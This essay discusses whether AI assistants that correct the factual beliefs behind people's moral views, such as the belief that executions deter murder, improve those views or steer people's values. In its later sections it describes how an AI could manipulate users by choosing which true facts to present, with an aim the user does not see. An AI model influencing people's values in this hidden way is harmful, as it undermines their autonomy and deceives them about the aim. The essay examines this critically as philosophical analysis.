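# AI correction of the factual beliefs behind people's moral views

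## How moral views rest on factual beliefs

Many moral opinions depend partly on factual beliefs. People who favor a punishment, a tax or a medical practice often do so because they expect it to have certain effects, and some of those expectations are wrong. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now talk with very large numbers of people and correct their factual mistakes, including some that support their moral opinions. Moral philosophers have long considered what happens to an opinion after such a correction. The problem has become a practical one because a few systems now do so much of the correcting.

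### A worked case: the death penalty and deterrence

Suppose that a woman, Ruth, supports the death penalty, and that when a friend asks why, she says that executions deter murder. Her view has three parts:

- a principle: the state should use a harsh punishment if it prevents murders that a milder one would not prevent
- a supporting factual belief, meaning an empirical belief on which a moral verdict partly rests: executions prevent murders that long prison sentences would not
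- a moral verdict, meaning a judgement that a particular act, practice or policy is right, wrong, better or worse: the state should keep the death penalty

The verdict follows only from the principle and the belief together. When Ruth asks an AI assistant to help her write a letter to a newspaper, the assistant shows her evidence against her belief.

*Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, reviewed more than three decades of studies. Some found that executions save many lives, others that they increase homicides, and others that they make no difference. None of the studies accounted for the severity of prison sentences for murder, although the relevant question is whether executions deter more than those sentences do. Nor did any of them establish how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution, which is hard even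 for researchers to estimate, since only 15 per cent of people sentenced to death since 1976 had been executed. The committee concluded that the research is "not informative about whether capital punishment decreases, increases, or has no effect" on homicide. An assistant that told Ruth "executions do not deter murder" would therefore be replacing one unsupported claim with another. It can truthfully tell her that nobody has shown that they do. Ruth may still think deterrence likely, but she can't cite the research as evidence for it.

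Suppose this is enough to make her stop believing that executions deter. She may then withdraw her support for executions, because she had no other reason to favour them and still thinks that only prevention could justify them. When a change in a factual belief carries over in this way to the verdict that rested on it, the effect is called transfer.

But Ruth's verdict may also stay the same, because it had other grounds. Perhaps she always thought that murderers deserve to die, and talked about deterrence because it sounded less vengeful. In that case, losing the deterrence argument doesn't affect her real reason. She can consistently keep her verdict, since a conclusion may still be true on some other basis when a premise fails.

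Or the principle itself may change. Suppose the assistant dwelt on wrongful convictions while explaining the studies, and Ruth comes away thinking that the state should never kill a prisoner, even to save lives. Or suppose she can't bear to give up her verdict, so she starts to believe in retribution, which had never moved her before. The facts about deterrence don't account for either change.

Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing what Ruth valued beforehand. If she now opposes the death penalty, she may have applied her old principle to new information or adopted a new principle. If she still supports it, she may have held her retributive reasons for decades or formed them recently. A survey that records only her verdict can't separate these cases.

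American polls suggest that a good deal of support for the death penalty rests on grounds other than deterrence. In May 2003 Gallup asked supporters to explain their position in their own words. Thirty-seven per cent gave some version of "an eye for an eye", and 11 per cent mentioned deterrence or setting an example, compared with 8 to 10 per cent in the polls of 1991, 2000 and 2001. Another common answer, that executions save taxpayers money, is also a factual belief, and it reached 20 per cent in 2001. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Gallup Poll Reveals Growing Number of Americans Favors Life Without Parole*, 65 per cent of Americans supported the death penalty in May 2006, while only 34 per cent thought that it deterred murder. So at least 31 per cent of Americans, nearly half of all supporters, supported it without believing in deterrence.

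Bunk, a website on American history, describes a study in which Hans Zeisel and Alec Gallup found that support for the death penalty fell from 71 to 55 per cent when respondents encountered evidence against deterrence. If nobody moved the other way, a little under a quarter of the supporters changed their answer. The change may not have outlasted the interview, and all of these numbers are old. Still, they make it unlikely that most people are like a Ruth whose whole case was deterrence. In the same study, a fifth of the people who did not favour the death penalty thought that it deterred murder, so people can also hold a relevant factual belief without basing their verdict on it.

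### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, described the same structure in disagreements between people. Two people disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that can't both be true and neither is content to leave the other's belief alone. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, so that their attitudes can't both be satisfied, and again neither will let the matter rest.

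Stevenson's main example is a wage dispute in which the union says that the workers ought to get more and the company says that they ought not. The two sides may disagree in belief about the cost of living or about how much the company earns. They also disagree in attitude, and Stevenson argued that this disagreement determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will dismiss the point, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to wages now. If the company comes to favor higher pay, the union will stop arguing about living costs, even if the two sides never agree on the figures. But the dispute will continue if they agree on all the figures and still want different things.

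Charles Stevenson argued that factual evidence can change people's attitudes only by changing their beliefs. A child stops wanting to touch a live coal, for example, on learning that it burns. But he thought we usually don't know at the start of a dispute whether attitudes will follow beliefs. Two people could share every factual belief, make no mistake in reasoning and still differ because of temperament, upbringing or social position. He declined to guess how often this happens. He thought it useful to argue as though agreement on facts would bring agreement on values, because people who assume this keep looking for errors in each other's beliefs, but he saw no evidence that the assumption was true. An AI that corrects someone's belief about deterrence relies on the same assumption.

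He also distinguishes attitudes from beliefs about other people's attitudes. If one man thinks that most voters favour a tax and another thinks that they don't, the two disagree in belief, and a poll can settle the disagreement whatever either man thinks of the tax. A false belief about what other people approve of, think or do is called a misperceived norm, and an AI can correct it as it would correct a wrong date.

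Stevenson also distinguished two ways of changing an attitude through language, which he called "reason" and "persuasion" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charles Leslie Stevenson*). Reason works by stating facts that may alter the attitude. Persuasion works by other verbal means, such as loaded words, metaphor, repetition and tone. The distinction is not entirely clear, because he counted as a reason any factual statement that a speaker considers likely to alter attitudes. Richard Brandt, who later proposed his own method for testing desires against the facts, objected that this counts irrelevant statements as reasons. He gave the example of a man who turns against socialized medicine at the thought that approving of it would get him thrown out of his favourite club, which has no bearing on whether socialized medicine is a good idea. Stevenson replied that calling a reason irrelevant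 means saying that it ought not to make a difference, which is itself an ethical judgement that he had not set out to make.

Both of them have a point that applies to AI. An assistant could truthfully tell Ruth that most of her colleagues oppose the death penalty, and she might change her mind to fit in. That the claim is true doesn't settle whether it should have changed her mind.

### Fundamental values and derived verdicts

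In the version where deterrence was Ruth's only reason, her verdict is derived, meaning that she holds it because of something else she values and a belief about the world. A fundamental value is a moral commitment that does not depend on a further empirical belief. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave a sharper definition in 1967, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam quotes and discusses in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004). Sen calls a value judgement "basic" to a person if no conceivable revision of factual assumptions would make that person revise it, and "non-basic" otherwise.

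Whether a judgement is basic in Sen's sense depends on the person who holds it. "The state should keep the death penalty" may be non-basic for Ruth and basic for her neighbour, in which case the same factual correction could change Ruth's mind but not her neighbour's. One fact that would change Ruth's mind is enough to show that her judgement is non-basic, but nobody can check every conceivable fact to show that her neighbour's is basic. In practice, people learn what their moral judgements rest on partly by having a factual belief behind them corrected.

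The factual and moral components of a view are sometimes easy to separate. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, an essay on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, considers the judgement that being gay is morally wrong because it is unnatural. The claim that being gay is unnatural is empirical, and it is false on any standard reading of "natural", since homosexual behaviour is quite common in other animal species. Evidence about animals can't refute the principle that unnatural things are wrong, but a counterexample such as dental anaesthesia, which is unnatural and seems good, can cast doubt on it. An AI that reports the animal evidence is correcting a factual belief, whereas raising the anaesthesia example means arguing about the principle, which may be entirely proper but is a different activity.

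Putnam doubted that the factual and evaluative parts of a moral view can always be separated. Sen had treated "capital punishment is barbarous" as a call for abolition joined to the claim that capital punishment has features people usually associate with barbarity. Putnam answered that it is no contradiction to say that many people fail to see that capital punishment is barbarous, so "barbarous" can't simply mean "has features people usually associate with barbarity." "Cruel" and "courageous" also describe and evaluate at once. The two parts of Ruth's view are easy to separate because "executions lower the murder rate" contains so little evaluation. If the assistant had told her that lethal injection is cruel, it would be much harder to say whether it had corrected a factual belief or promoted a value.

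### What an AI correction is in practice

A factual correction means giving someone evidence that a factual belief supporting one of their moral views is false, with the aim that they give up that belief. AI systems do this in at least three settings, which differ in who set the aim.

Ruth wanted help with a letter, and the assistant volunteered a correction by mentioning the state of the evidence. The developer had trained the assistant to be accurate and to flag false claims in general, and in this case the claim happened to be about deterrence.

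She might instead have asked, "Is it true that the death penalty deters murder?" In that case she herself wants her belief checked, though she may not want advice on the death penalty.

In the remaining setting, somebody has built or instructed a system to change a particular belief. The clearest example is the debunking dialogue, in which a language model (the kind of AI system behind chat assistants) has instructions to argue, with evidence, against a false belief that the person has stated. In experiments, such dialogues have lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories. The system's operator, which might be a university, a health agency or a political campaign, sets the aim, and the person may or may not know what that aim is.

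Ruth could receive the same sentence about the committee in any of these ways. They differ in how much say she had in the matter and how much reason she has to ask why she is hearing about this belief rather than another.

### Moral progress and moral drift

Whether correcting factual beliefs improves moral views depends on what counts as improvement. Moral progress is change in moral views for the better, and in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell measure it against the status quo rather than a final destination. To call a change progress is to claim both that it happened and that the new state is morally better, and they make such claims only about particular changes. They study societies, so changes in individual beliefs interest them only when enough people are involved to alter practices and institutions. A correction from one friend to another rarely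 reaches that many people, but the same correction from a widely used assistant might.

They also ask how a change came about. If a natural change in the environment wiped out many infectious diseases, the world would be better, but it would be odd to call that moral progress. The case is less clear for the Emperor Caracalla, who extended Roman citizenship to free men across the empire in 212, possibly to raise taxes and recruit soldiers. Moral progress in the robust sense has to involve people's moral capacities, such as the ability to weigh arguments and stay consistent, or an improvement in those capacities. If Ruth had stopped supporting the death penalty because she was tired of arguing with a machine, that would not be progress in the robust sense, even if abolition is right.

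Moral drift is a change in someone's moral views that is neither an improvement nor prompted by good reasons. Suppose Ruth uses an AI assistant for a year. It discusses punishment only in terms of crime rates, and she slowly loses her sense that wrongdoers deserve anything. No one has argued her out of it, she couldn't say why she lost it, and her new view is no better than the old one.

Some changes fit neither description. Someone who opposes torture only because she believes it never yields accurate information could learn of one well-documented case in which it did, reason correctly from there, and end up with a worse view. People also disagree about which changes are improvements. Buchanan and Powell list the abolition of at least the cruellest punishments among their apparent instances of progress, but a convinced retributivist needn't accept that falling support for executions is progress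 too. It would be circular to judge AI corrections by whether they lead people to the moral views one already prefers.

People disagree about whether AI correction of the factual beliefs behind people's moral views improves those views or steers people's values while appearing only to give them facts. Some argue that a moral view based on fewer factual errors is better by the person's own standards, so correcting the errors helps her whatever she concludes. Others argue that an AI influences values by choosing which errors to correct and how to present the corrections, even when everything it tells people is true. A third group finds both positions too general, and thinks the answer depends on whether the AI is open about its aim, shows its evidence and leaves the moral conclusion to the person.

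## The case that correcting factual errors improves moral views

Supporters of factual correction can argue for it without claiming to know which moral views are right, because they start from the principles a person already has. If Ruth supports executions only because she believes they deter crime, correcting a mistake in that belief helps her act on what she already cares about. This argument suits an AI system that talks to people of every moral outlook, because the system needs accurate information about deterrence but doesn't need an opinion on the death penalty.

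### The argument in three steps

The argument has three premises:

1. If someone derives a moral verdict from a false factual belief, her own principles do not support that verdict.
2. If she replaces the false belief with a true one and keeps her principles, she arrives at the verdict that her principles do support.
3. Moving from a verdict that her principles do not support to one that they do is an improvement.

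It follows that correcting the false belief behind a moral verdict improves the person's moral view.

The argument covers only moral views that people derive from the false belief, so it doesn't apply to Ruth if she also believes in retribution. It also doesn't imply that someone who held the false belief was foolish. A jury that convicts an innocent man on strong evidence may have reasoned well, but the court still has to release him when the real culprit confesses.

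A harder problem is that there may be no true belief to replace the false one, as with the inconclusive research on deterrence. Ruth's principle gives her no guidance when nobody knows whether executions prevent murders, so she needs a further principle about who bears the burden of proof. She might think that the state must never kill without good evidence that killing saves lives, or that it is worse to risk the lives of future victims. Two people who began with the same principle and accepted the same correction could disagree here without either making a factual mistake. In such cases the correction removes a reason for the person's view and raises a moral question she hadn't had to answer before.

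### Duncker on usury and shared principles

Correcting factual errors would make each person's moral view tidier but do little to reduce disagreement if people who disagree mostly have different fundamental values. In "Ethical Relativity?" (1939), the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker gave a reason to expect more from correction. Relativists had pointed out that societies judge the same practices in opposite ways. Duncker asked whether these societies were really judging the same thing.

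Duncker's main example, retold in Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, was lending at interest. In biblical times people mostly borrowed out of desperate need, so a lender who charged interest profited from their distress. Under capitalism people borrow to invest, and the lender takes a share of the profit. "Interest no longer means an exploitation of necessities or passions," Duncker wrote. A person who objects to exploiting the needy can condemn the first kind of loan and accept the second without changing any principle. Duncker proposed that, in general, groups who value an act differently also understand it differently, while the relation between what an act means to people and how they value it stays the same.

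The psychologist Solomon Asch developed the idea in his textbook *Social Psychology* (1952), with a case that depends more plainly on a belief. Some societies thought it a duty to kill one's parents before they grew old, and believed that people spend the afterlife in the state of health in which they died. A son who believed this would have reason to kill his father early out of the same concern for a parent's welfare that leads sons elsewhere to pay for a good nursing home.

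If Duncker and Asch are right, people's principles differ much less than their verdicts do, and correcting beliefs could resolve many moral disputes. But their examples don't quite fit the three-step argument. Nobody in the usury case believed anything false, since loans really had changed. The belief about the afterlife may be false, but an assistant has no evidence against it. "Meaning" also covers more than factual belief. Ragsdale applies Duncker's analysis to abortion, where the two sides differ over whether the fetus is a fully human being. Evidence about fetal development bears on that question, but it's hard to see how it could settle the question alone, because people also disagree about what being fully human requires.

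The thesis also risks becoming impossible to refute. In Ragsdale's own research, people ranked a list of values by importance, and those who ranked equality high tended to mean something different by it from those who ranked it low. A defender of Duncker can always look for such a difference, and with enough patience will probably find one. A case where two groups understand an act in the same way and still judge it differently would count against Duncker.

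In *Ethical Theory* (1959), Richard Brandt described what he thought was a moral disagreement that didn't come from different factual beliefs. Hopi children in Arizona caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds often died, and adults saw little wrong in it. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, for instance that birds don't feel pain, and found none. He cautiously concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had different basic attitudes to the suffering of animals. One case doesn't show how common such differences are, and Brandt might have missed a relevant belief. But the case suggests that Duncker's claim isn't true of all moral disagreements, though it may be true of many.

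The developmental psychologist Cecilia Wainryb tested the link between factual beliefs and moral judgements more directly in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991). She varied "informational assumptions", her term for roughly what this report calls supporting factual beliefs. For example, people who thought that spanking teaches misbehaving children to behave were more willing to accept a parent doing it than people who thought that it doesn't. When she asked participants to suppose that the opposite was true, they tended to change their judgement to fit.

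Her experiments support the claim that a new factual belief can lead to a new moral verdict, at least on issues like spanking. But supposing a fact during an interview is easier than accepting it. A mother who has spanked her children for years can agree that spanking would be wrong if it taught them nothing, and still be sure that it taught them a great deal. Experiments on whether real corrections change moral attitudes come later in this report.

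### Firth's ideal observer and Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Duncker was describing how people judge, whereas the American philosopher Roderick Firth made factual knowledge part of what makes a moral judgement correct. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, Firth (1951) proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture all of them vividly. He has no personal stake and no passions that would bias him, he is consistent, and he is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left ethical facts out of the observer's knowledge to avoid a circular definition, in which the observer would have to know what is right before his reactions could settle it.

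Firth gave his ideal observer all of the non-ethical facts, rather than only the relevant ones, because deciding which facts are relevant to whether an act is right is already an ethical judgement. Brandt and Stevenson met the same difficulty in discussing a man who turns against socialized medicine for fear of losing his club.

Nobody is omniscient, so it's unclear how ordinary people could find out what such an observer would think. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, responds to this worry partly by arguing that many of the same problems arise for other moral theories. Some philosophers who propose AI systems as moral advisers have drawn on Firth's model, since a machine can store far more facts than a person.

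In Firth's theory, a person who gives up a false belief becomes more like the ideal observer in one respect. Her verdicts don't necessarily become more like his, because his depend on impartiality and consistency as well as knowledge. A businessman who learns exactly how much a safety rule costs him is better informed, but he may well judge the rule less fairly than before.

Brandt's proposals are closer to something a person could do. In *Ethical Theory* he tested moral judgements by what he called qualified attitudes. An attitude qualifies if it is informed and impartial, doesn't result from an abnormal state of mind, and fits into a consistent and general system of attitudes. Being informed is one condition among several, as it was for Firth.

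Twenty years later, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt turned from attitudes to desires and described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when it matters. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. Ruth, for instance, would call the committee's conclusion to mind whenever she felt drawn to executions, until the feeling either faded or turned out not to depend on deterrence.

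Brandt also required that the information have its effect without help from anyone's prestige, from evaluative language, from rewards or punishments, or from artificially induced feelings. Few conversations with an AI assistant would meet this standard, because many users treat the assistant as an authority and it is usually friendly to them. If Ruth changes her mind partly because the system seems to know everything, then by Brandt's standard we don't yet know what effect the fact about deterrence would have by itself.

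Some malicious desires might survive any amount of vivid information, and on Brandt's definition they would count as rational. So his theory supports the claim that correction brings people closer to what they would want if they saw the facts clearly, but it leaves open whether they would want the right things.

### True facts that make a verdict worse

Suppose an official believes that the state should support only people who are useful to it. He approves pensions for some disabled people in his district because he wrongly believes they do valuable craft work at home. An assistant helping with his report corrects the mistake, and he cancels the pensions. He has reasoned correctly from his principle and a true belief, and his new decision fits the principle better than the old one did, but it is morally worse.

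People with such principles often have no relevant false belief to correct. Buchanan and Powell discuss a letter that Tocqueville quotes in *Democracy in America*, from an aristocratic woman in pre-revolutionary France to her daughter. She writes as a kind and thoughtful grandmother, then mentions that after a protest against taxes in the village by the family's estate, the authorities broke the leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She thinks the punishments set a fine example. She knew what had happened to her neighbours but had no sense that their suffering mattered, which Tocqueville traced to the enormous distance in rank between them.

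Defenders of correction can reply in two ways. The first is to make a weaker claim. They can say that the official's view has improved in one respect, since it is now consistent with the facts and with his own commitments, but has become worse overall because those commitments are bad. "Improvement" then means improvement by the person's own standards, which makes the third step of the argument nearly true by definition. But the conclusion no longer gives an outsider much reason to welcome the correction.

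The other reply is that most people's principles are decent, so correction will usually lead to better verdicts by anyone's standards. Most people do object to pointless suffering and to punishing the innocent. If Duncker was even roughly right, the official is an exception. But this is an empirical claim about how common decent principles are, and the three-step argument does not support it.

Even someone with excellent principles can reach a worse verdict after a true correction, if it fixes only one of two mistakes that cancelled out. Suppose Omar has to judge whether it is right to force the residents of a care home to leave before a flood. Moving very frail people kills some of them, so he thinks the evacuation is right if it saves more people than it kills. In fact, it would save 30 people from drowning, and 10 would die from the strain of the move. Omar has both figures wrong by the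 same amount and in the same direction, so his errors cancel out.

| What Omar believes | Saved from the flood | Killed by the move | Net lives saved | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors | 60 | 40 | 20 | Evacuate |
| After correcting only the flood figure | 30 | 40 | −10 | Do not evacuate |
| After correcting only the figure for the move | 60 | 10 | 50 | Evacuate |
| After correcting both | 30 | 10 | 20 | Evacuate |

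Omar started with the right verdict and the right net figure. Someone then told him one true fact about the flood, and he reached a verdict that his own principle rejects on the true figures. The argument fails at its second step, from replacing the false belief to having the verdict that the principle supports. That step is safe only when the person has no other false belief that matters to the verdict.

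Examples like this are easy to invent, so we should ask how often to expect them. Suppose that over many such cases Omar's errors average out to zero, with a standard deviation of s₁ for the flood, a standard deviation of s₂ for the move, and a correlation of r between the two. The average squared error in his net figure is then s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂. Correcting the flood figure changes it to s₂², so the correction makes his net figure more accurate on average whenever s₁ is greater than 2r·s₂. If his errors are unrelated, r is zero and correcting either one helps on average. If the two standard deviations are equal, correcting one error makes his net figure less accurate on average when r is above 0.5.

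The case for correcting a single error is good when people's errors are independent of each other, and weaker when they tend to go together. Omar's errors would go together if he got both figures from a source that exaggerates everything, or if he worked backwards from his conclusion. He may know from long experience that evacuating is right, have heard an inflated figure for the deaths, and have persuaded himself that the flood must be correspondingly terrible. People do hold sound moral views for bad stated reasons, so it's a mistake to judge a view by the reason they give. An AI assistant usually sees only the belief the user mentioned. It could ask what else the verdict depends on before correcting anything, though in most conversations nobody would expect it to.

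### Whether facts can be presented neutrally

Firth's solution to offsetting errors was to correct all of them. In the 1980s and 1990s, several philosophers argued that this doesn't work because there is no neutral way to give a person all the facts. They were mostly criticizing theories like Brandt's, which hold that what is good for someone depends on what she would want with full information.

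David Velleman, in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988), focused on the requirement that the person represent the facts vividly. The same facts can be presented as a sentence, a graph, a photograph or a story, and people respond differently to each. Ruth might read that a certain number of death row prisoners turned out to be innocent, or watch a long interview with one of them. Both are accurate. If she ends up opposing executions after the interview but not after the statistic, then "what Ruth would want if she were fully informed" has no single answer. Asking for the most vivid form doesn't help, because Ruth could equally well watch an interview with a murder victim's mother.

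David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), and Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), raised a problem about the order in which a person experiences different lives. To compare lives, she would need to know what each is like. She could try them one after another, but each would colour how she saw the next. Sobel pointed out that someone who already knows the modern world can't find out what it is like to be an Amish person who has never encountered its other options. Her memory could be wiped between lives, but she would need all the memories back to compare them, and they would return in some order, which raises the same problem. Rosati argued further that someone who had been through all these lives might be so changed that it's unclear why her preferences should have authority over the person who started.

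Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) offers one answer, though it appeared before these objections. Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual, uninformed person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. Because the informed person only gives advice, his own strange new tastes don't affect the answer. The problem of order remains, because the adviser still had to learn the facts in some order.

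Lonnie's case suggests a better reply, which is that ordinary correction doesn't need full information. Lonnie needs one fact, and it would help him equally whether he read it in a leaflet or heard it from a doctor, because he already wants to feel better and only needs to know how. Ruth's original principle works the same way. If all that matters is whether executions prevent murders, the relevant fact is the number of murders prevented, and she should reach the same verdict whether she sees it in a table or a graph.

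This reply works for people with one clear principle that determines which facts matter. It is weaker for most people, who care about several things at once. If Ruth cares about preventing murders, giving murderers what they deserve and not killing the innocent, each fact she hears makes one of these concerns more prominent. An hour spent learning about wrongful convictions may change how much weight she gives to deterrence and desert without changing her beliefs about either. It seems sensible to count only the verdicts she would reach under every reasonable way of ordering and presenting the facts, but there may be no such verdict on the hardest questions.

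Defenders of correction also have to be careful not to use both replies at once, because the reply about offsetting errors calls for giving people more facts, while the reply about presentation calls for giving them only a few. A middle course is to correct every factual belief that a particular verdict depends on. For Omar that means two numbers, and their order doesn't matter as long as he waits for both before judging. For a view about immigration or the treatment of prisoners, the list of beliefs to correct could be very long.

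### Better facts and moral progress

Even if correction works as the argument describes, it may not count as moral progress. Buchanan and Powell list ten types of moral progress, and better factual belief is not one of them. Their list includes better compliance with valid moral norms, better moral concepts, and better motivation, reasoning and understanding of justice. It also includes "proper demoralization", in which people rightly stop condemning something, such as interracial marriage or lending at interest, and "proper moralization", in which they rightly start condemning something, such as duelling or torture.

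Buchanan and Powell hold that judgements about moral progress are more reliable when people have good factual information, including information about the consequences of following a norm, and can deliberate without shutting out other points of view. They also suspect that gains in moral concepts and moral reasoning are only epistemic progress, not moral progress, unless they lead to better compliance, motivation or virtue. If they are right, a more accurate belief about deterrence can hardly be moral progress unless it leads to such improvements.

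They also describe how a false belief can help create the conditions that seem to confirm it. In a society that allows women only the most basic schooling and confines them to menial work, people will rarely see a woman show what she could do. Their experience will seem to confirm that women are less rational, and they will then use that belief to justify the exclusion. An assistant that truthfully reported women's achievements in such a society would strengthen the false belief about their abilities. To correct it, the assistant would have to explain why women had achieved so little there, and people might not accept the explanation until women had been given a chance. Buchanan and Powell conclude that people may have to make some progress against an injustice before they can understand it properly.

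In *A Better Ape* (2022), the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue that people who form accurate beliefs about the world and those who live in it tend to revise their norms toward inclusion and equality. These include beliefs about what people are like, for instance that women can excel in high positions, and beliefs about how others are treated, for instance that animals in factory farms suffer badly. On their account, people who learn such things notice that they are treating similar cases differently, and they change the less defensible judgement.

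Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, found almost no evidence for this. Some of what exists comes from experiments on variants of the trolley problem, in which an agent can save five people by causing one person's death. Participants were more likely to rate pushing a man to his death and diverting a trolley as equivalent if they read about the pushing first. Kumar and Campbell take this as a sign that people were trying to be consistent. But the order changed the average rating by only half a point on a seven-point scale, other explanations are available, and judgments about trolleys are very different from a change like the abolition of slavery. Small changes could add up if people reasoned often and the changes lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no research that measures how often people reason this way or how long the changes last.

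The historical evidence has different problems. Kumar and Campbell mostly show that people gained access to better information, which doesn't mean that they took it in. Over three decades, the internet has made scientific information much easier to get, but average scientific knowledge has barely changed. Even if a society's factual and moral beliefs both improved over the same period, they may have improved in different people. The moral change could also have come first, since someone who has lost a prejudice against a group may then seek out its members and learn more about them. Or a third factor, such as growing prosperity, education or the pressure to conform, could have caused both changes.

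Even if better information did improve moral views, it might have done so by changing people's feelings. Research on contact between groups suggests that contact reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge. Rehren and Blunden think the evidence so far shouldn't change anybody's mind in either direction about whether Kumar and Campbell are right. Their objections are strongest against historical cases. An experimenter who gives a correction to a random half of the participants knows which change came first and doesn't have to worry that prosperity or schooling explains the result.

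Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, raises a different objection about the historical record. He is responding to Michael Huemer, who argued that societies have converged on liberal values, such as moral equality, individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence, because those values are objectively true. Cofnas thinks self-interest and empathy explain the trend without appeal to moral truth. Most people have always disliked being bullied, so they demand better treatment when they gain some power, and others then follow their example. In 1780 an enslaved woman later known as Elizabeth Freeman heard a reading of the new Massachusetts constitution, which declared all men "born free and equal", and sued for her freedom and won.

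Life has also become safer. Cofnas points out that the murder rate in the United States has fallen by about half since the 1990s, and nobody thinks that Americans disapprove of murder more than they did then. As violence becomes rarer, people become more sensitive to it and find it easier to sympathize with strangers. He argues that natural selection gave humans empathy because it led them to help their relatives and cooperate, so the moral beliefs that come from it do not track moral truth. He adds that this removes one argument for moral truths but does not disprove their existence.

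Someone who argues that correcting factual errors improves people's moral views by their own standards can accept nearly all of Cofnas's argument, because that claim doesn't depend on objective moral truth. His argument does challenge the more ambitious hope that a better-informed public will move towards the right answers. If the great moral changes of the past came from shifts in power and security, they give little reason to expect accurate facts to produce similar changes.

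But some of his own examples involve facts. Abolitionists won support by handing out drawings of the conditions on transatlantic slave ships. A viewer who had imagined a hard but bearable voyage learned that she was wrong, and she turned against the trade because she already cared about suffering. Her belief about the ships had become more accurate, whatever the evolutionary origin of her sympathy. The drawings were also very vivid, and a table of deaths per voyage might have left her unmoved.

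## The case that factual correction by AI is influence on values

The abolitionists who handed out drawings of slave ships wanted to turn people against the slave trade, and anyone who took a drawing could guess that. When an AI assistant corrects Ruth's belief about deterrence, she has little reason to think of it as taking part in the debate over the death penalty, because it also helps her with recipes and tax forms. Critics of AI correction think this lets the people behind the assistant influence her values while she believes she is only learning facts.

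Their argument has four steps:

1. Somebody decides what the correction is meant to achieve.
2. That person, or a system following their instructions, chooses which true facts the listener hears and how much attention each one gets.
3. The listener thinks that only facts are at issue, so she doesn't examine the values behind the choice.
4. A few systems give much the same corrections to a very large number of people.

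If all four are true, a small group could move a society's moral views in a direction the society never considered, without telling anyone anything false.

In the strict sense, influence on values means changing someone's fundamental values, or the weights she gives them, rather than only her factual beliefs. If Ruth stops supporting executions because she applies her old principle to what she has learned, the critics can complain only that somebody else chose which way her verdict would move. But she might also come to care less about what murderers deserve, because the conversation never touched on it. That would be influence on values in the strict sense, and the critics need evidence that it happens.

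### Choosing the aim and the facts

An assistant that tells Ruth only accurate facts still chooses which ones she hears. After giving the committee's conclusion about deterrence, it could add that courts have sentenced innocent people to death, or that some convicted murderers have killed again in prison. Both facts are true and relevant to her letter, but they would probably push her in different directions. Critics say that choosing which claims to correct can likewise favour one side, even if each correction is accurate.

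The obvious reply is that everyone who informs other people has to choose which facts to include. A history teacher with forty lessons for a century leaves out nearly everything, and newspaper editors decide what goes on the front page. If selecting facts were enough to count as influencing values, all teaching would count, and the charge against AI would mean little. Having an aim isn't suspicious in itself either. A health agency that corrects a myth about vaccines wants people to get vaccinated, and few people object.

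Writers on "nudges", which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, have had a similar dispute. A surgeon describing an operation has to mention either its survival rate or its fatality rate first. Some defenders of nudging conclude that choosing the order deliberately is not manipulative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle answers with the case of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Noggle also notes that the choice of which accurate information to present might manipulate people. Nutrition labels, for example, may lead shoppers to choose food for their health rather than for its taste.

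The subway case works well against somebody who selects facts in order to reduce support for the death penalty. It has much less force against a developer who trains an assistant to give whatever facts best answer the user's question, since that developer is more like a passenger who stumbles when the train brakes. People can also find out the aims of a newspaper or a school more easily than those of an assistant. Newspapers have known political leanings and parents can ask to see a syllabus, but a user can't inspect why an assistant mentioned one study and left out another. Still, plenty of people read a single newspaper without thinking about its leanings, so the difference is one of degree.

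### Hidden influence and accurate corrections

The step about what the listener notices draws on philosophical accounts of manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that online manipulation can cost people money but harms their autonomy more deeply. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Someone who persuades us offers reasons we can weigh, and someone who coerces us does so openly. A manipulator gets us to act on his plan while we think we are acting only on our own.

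On this account, people can manipulate others with true statements. Suppose a woman who loves martinis also worries about her weight, and her friends secretly agree to share accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She decides not to drink that evening, which is what she would have wanted on reflection. Susser and his co-authors still think her friends have manipulated her. They are similarly wary of Minnesota's campaign truthfully telling residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, if the state hid its purpose.

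They don't require people to disclose everything about how an influence works. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials put it there to frighten him off smoking, and he needn't know the psychology behind it. But if it turned out that the alcohol industry had paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, he would have good reason to feel manipulated, because his normally reliable assumption about the source was wrong.

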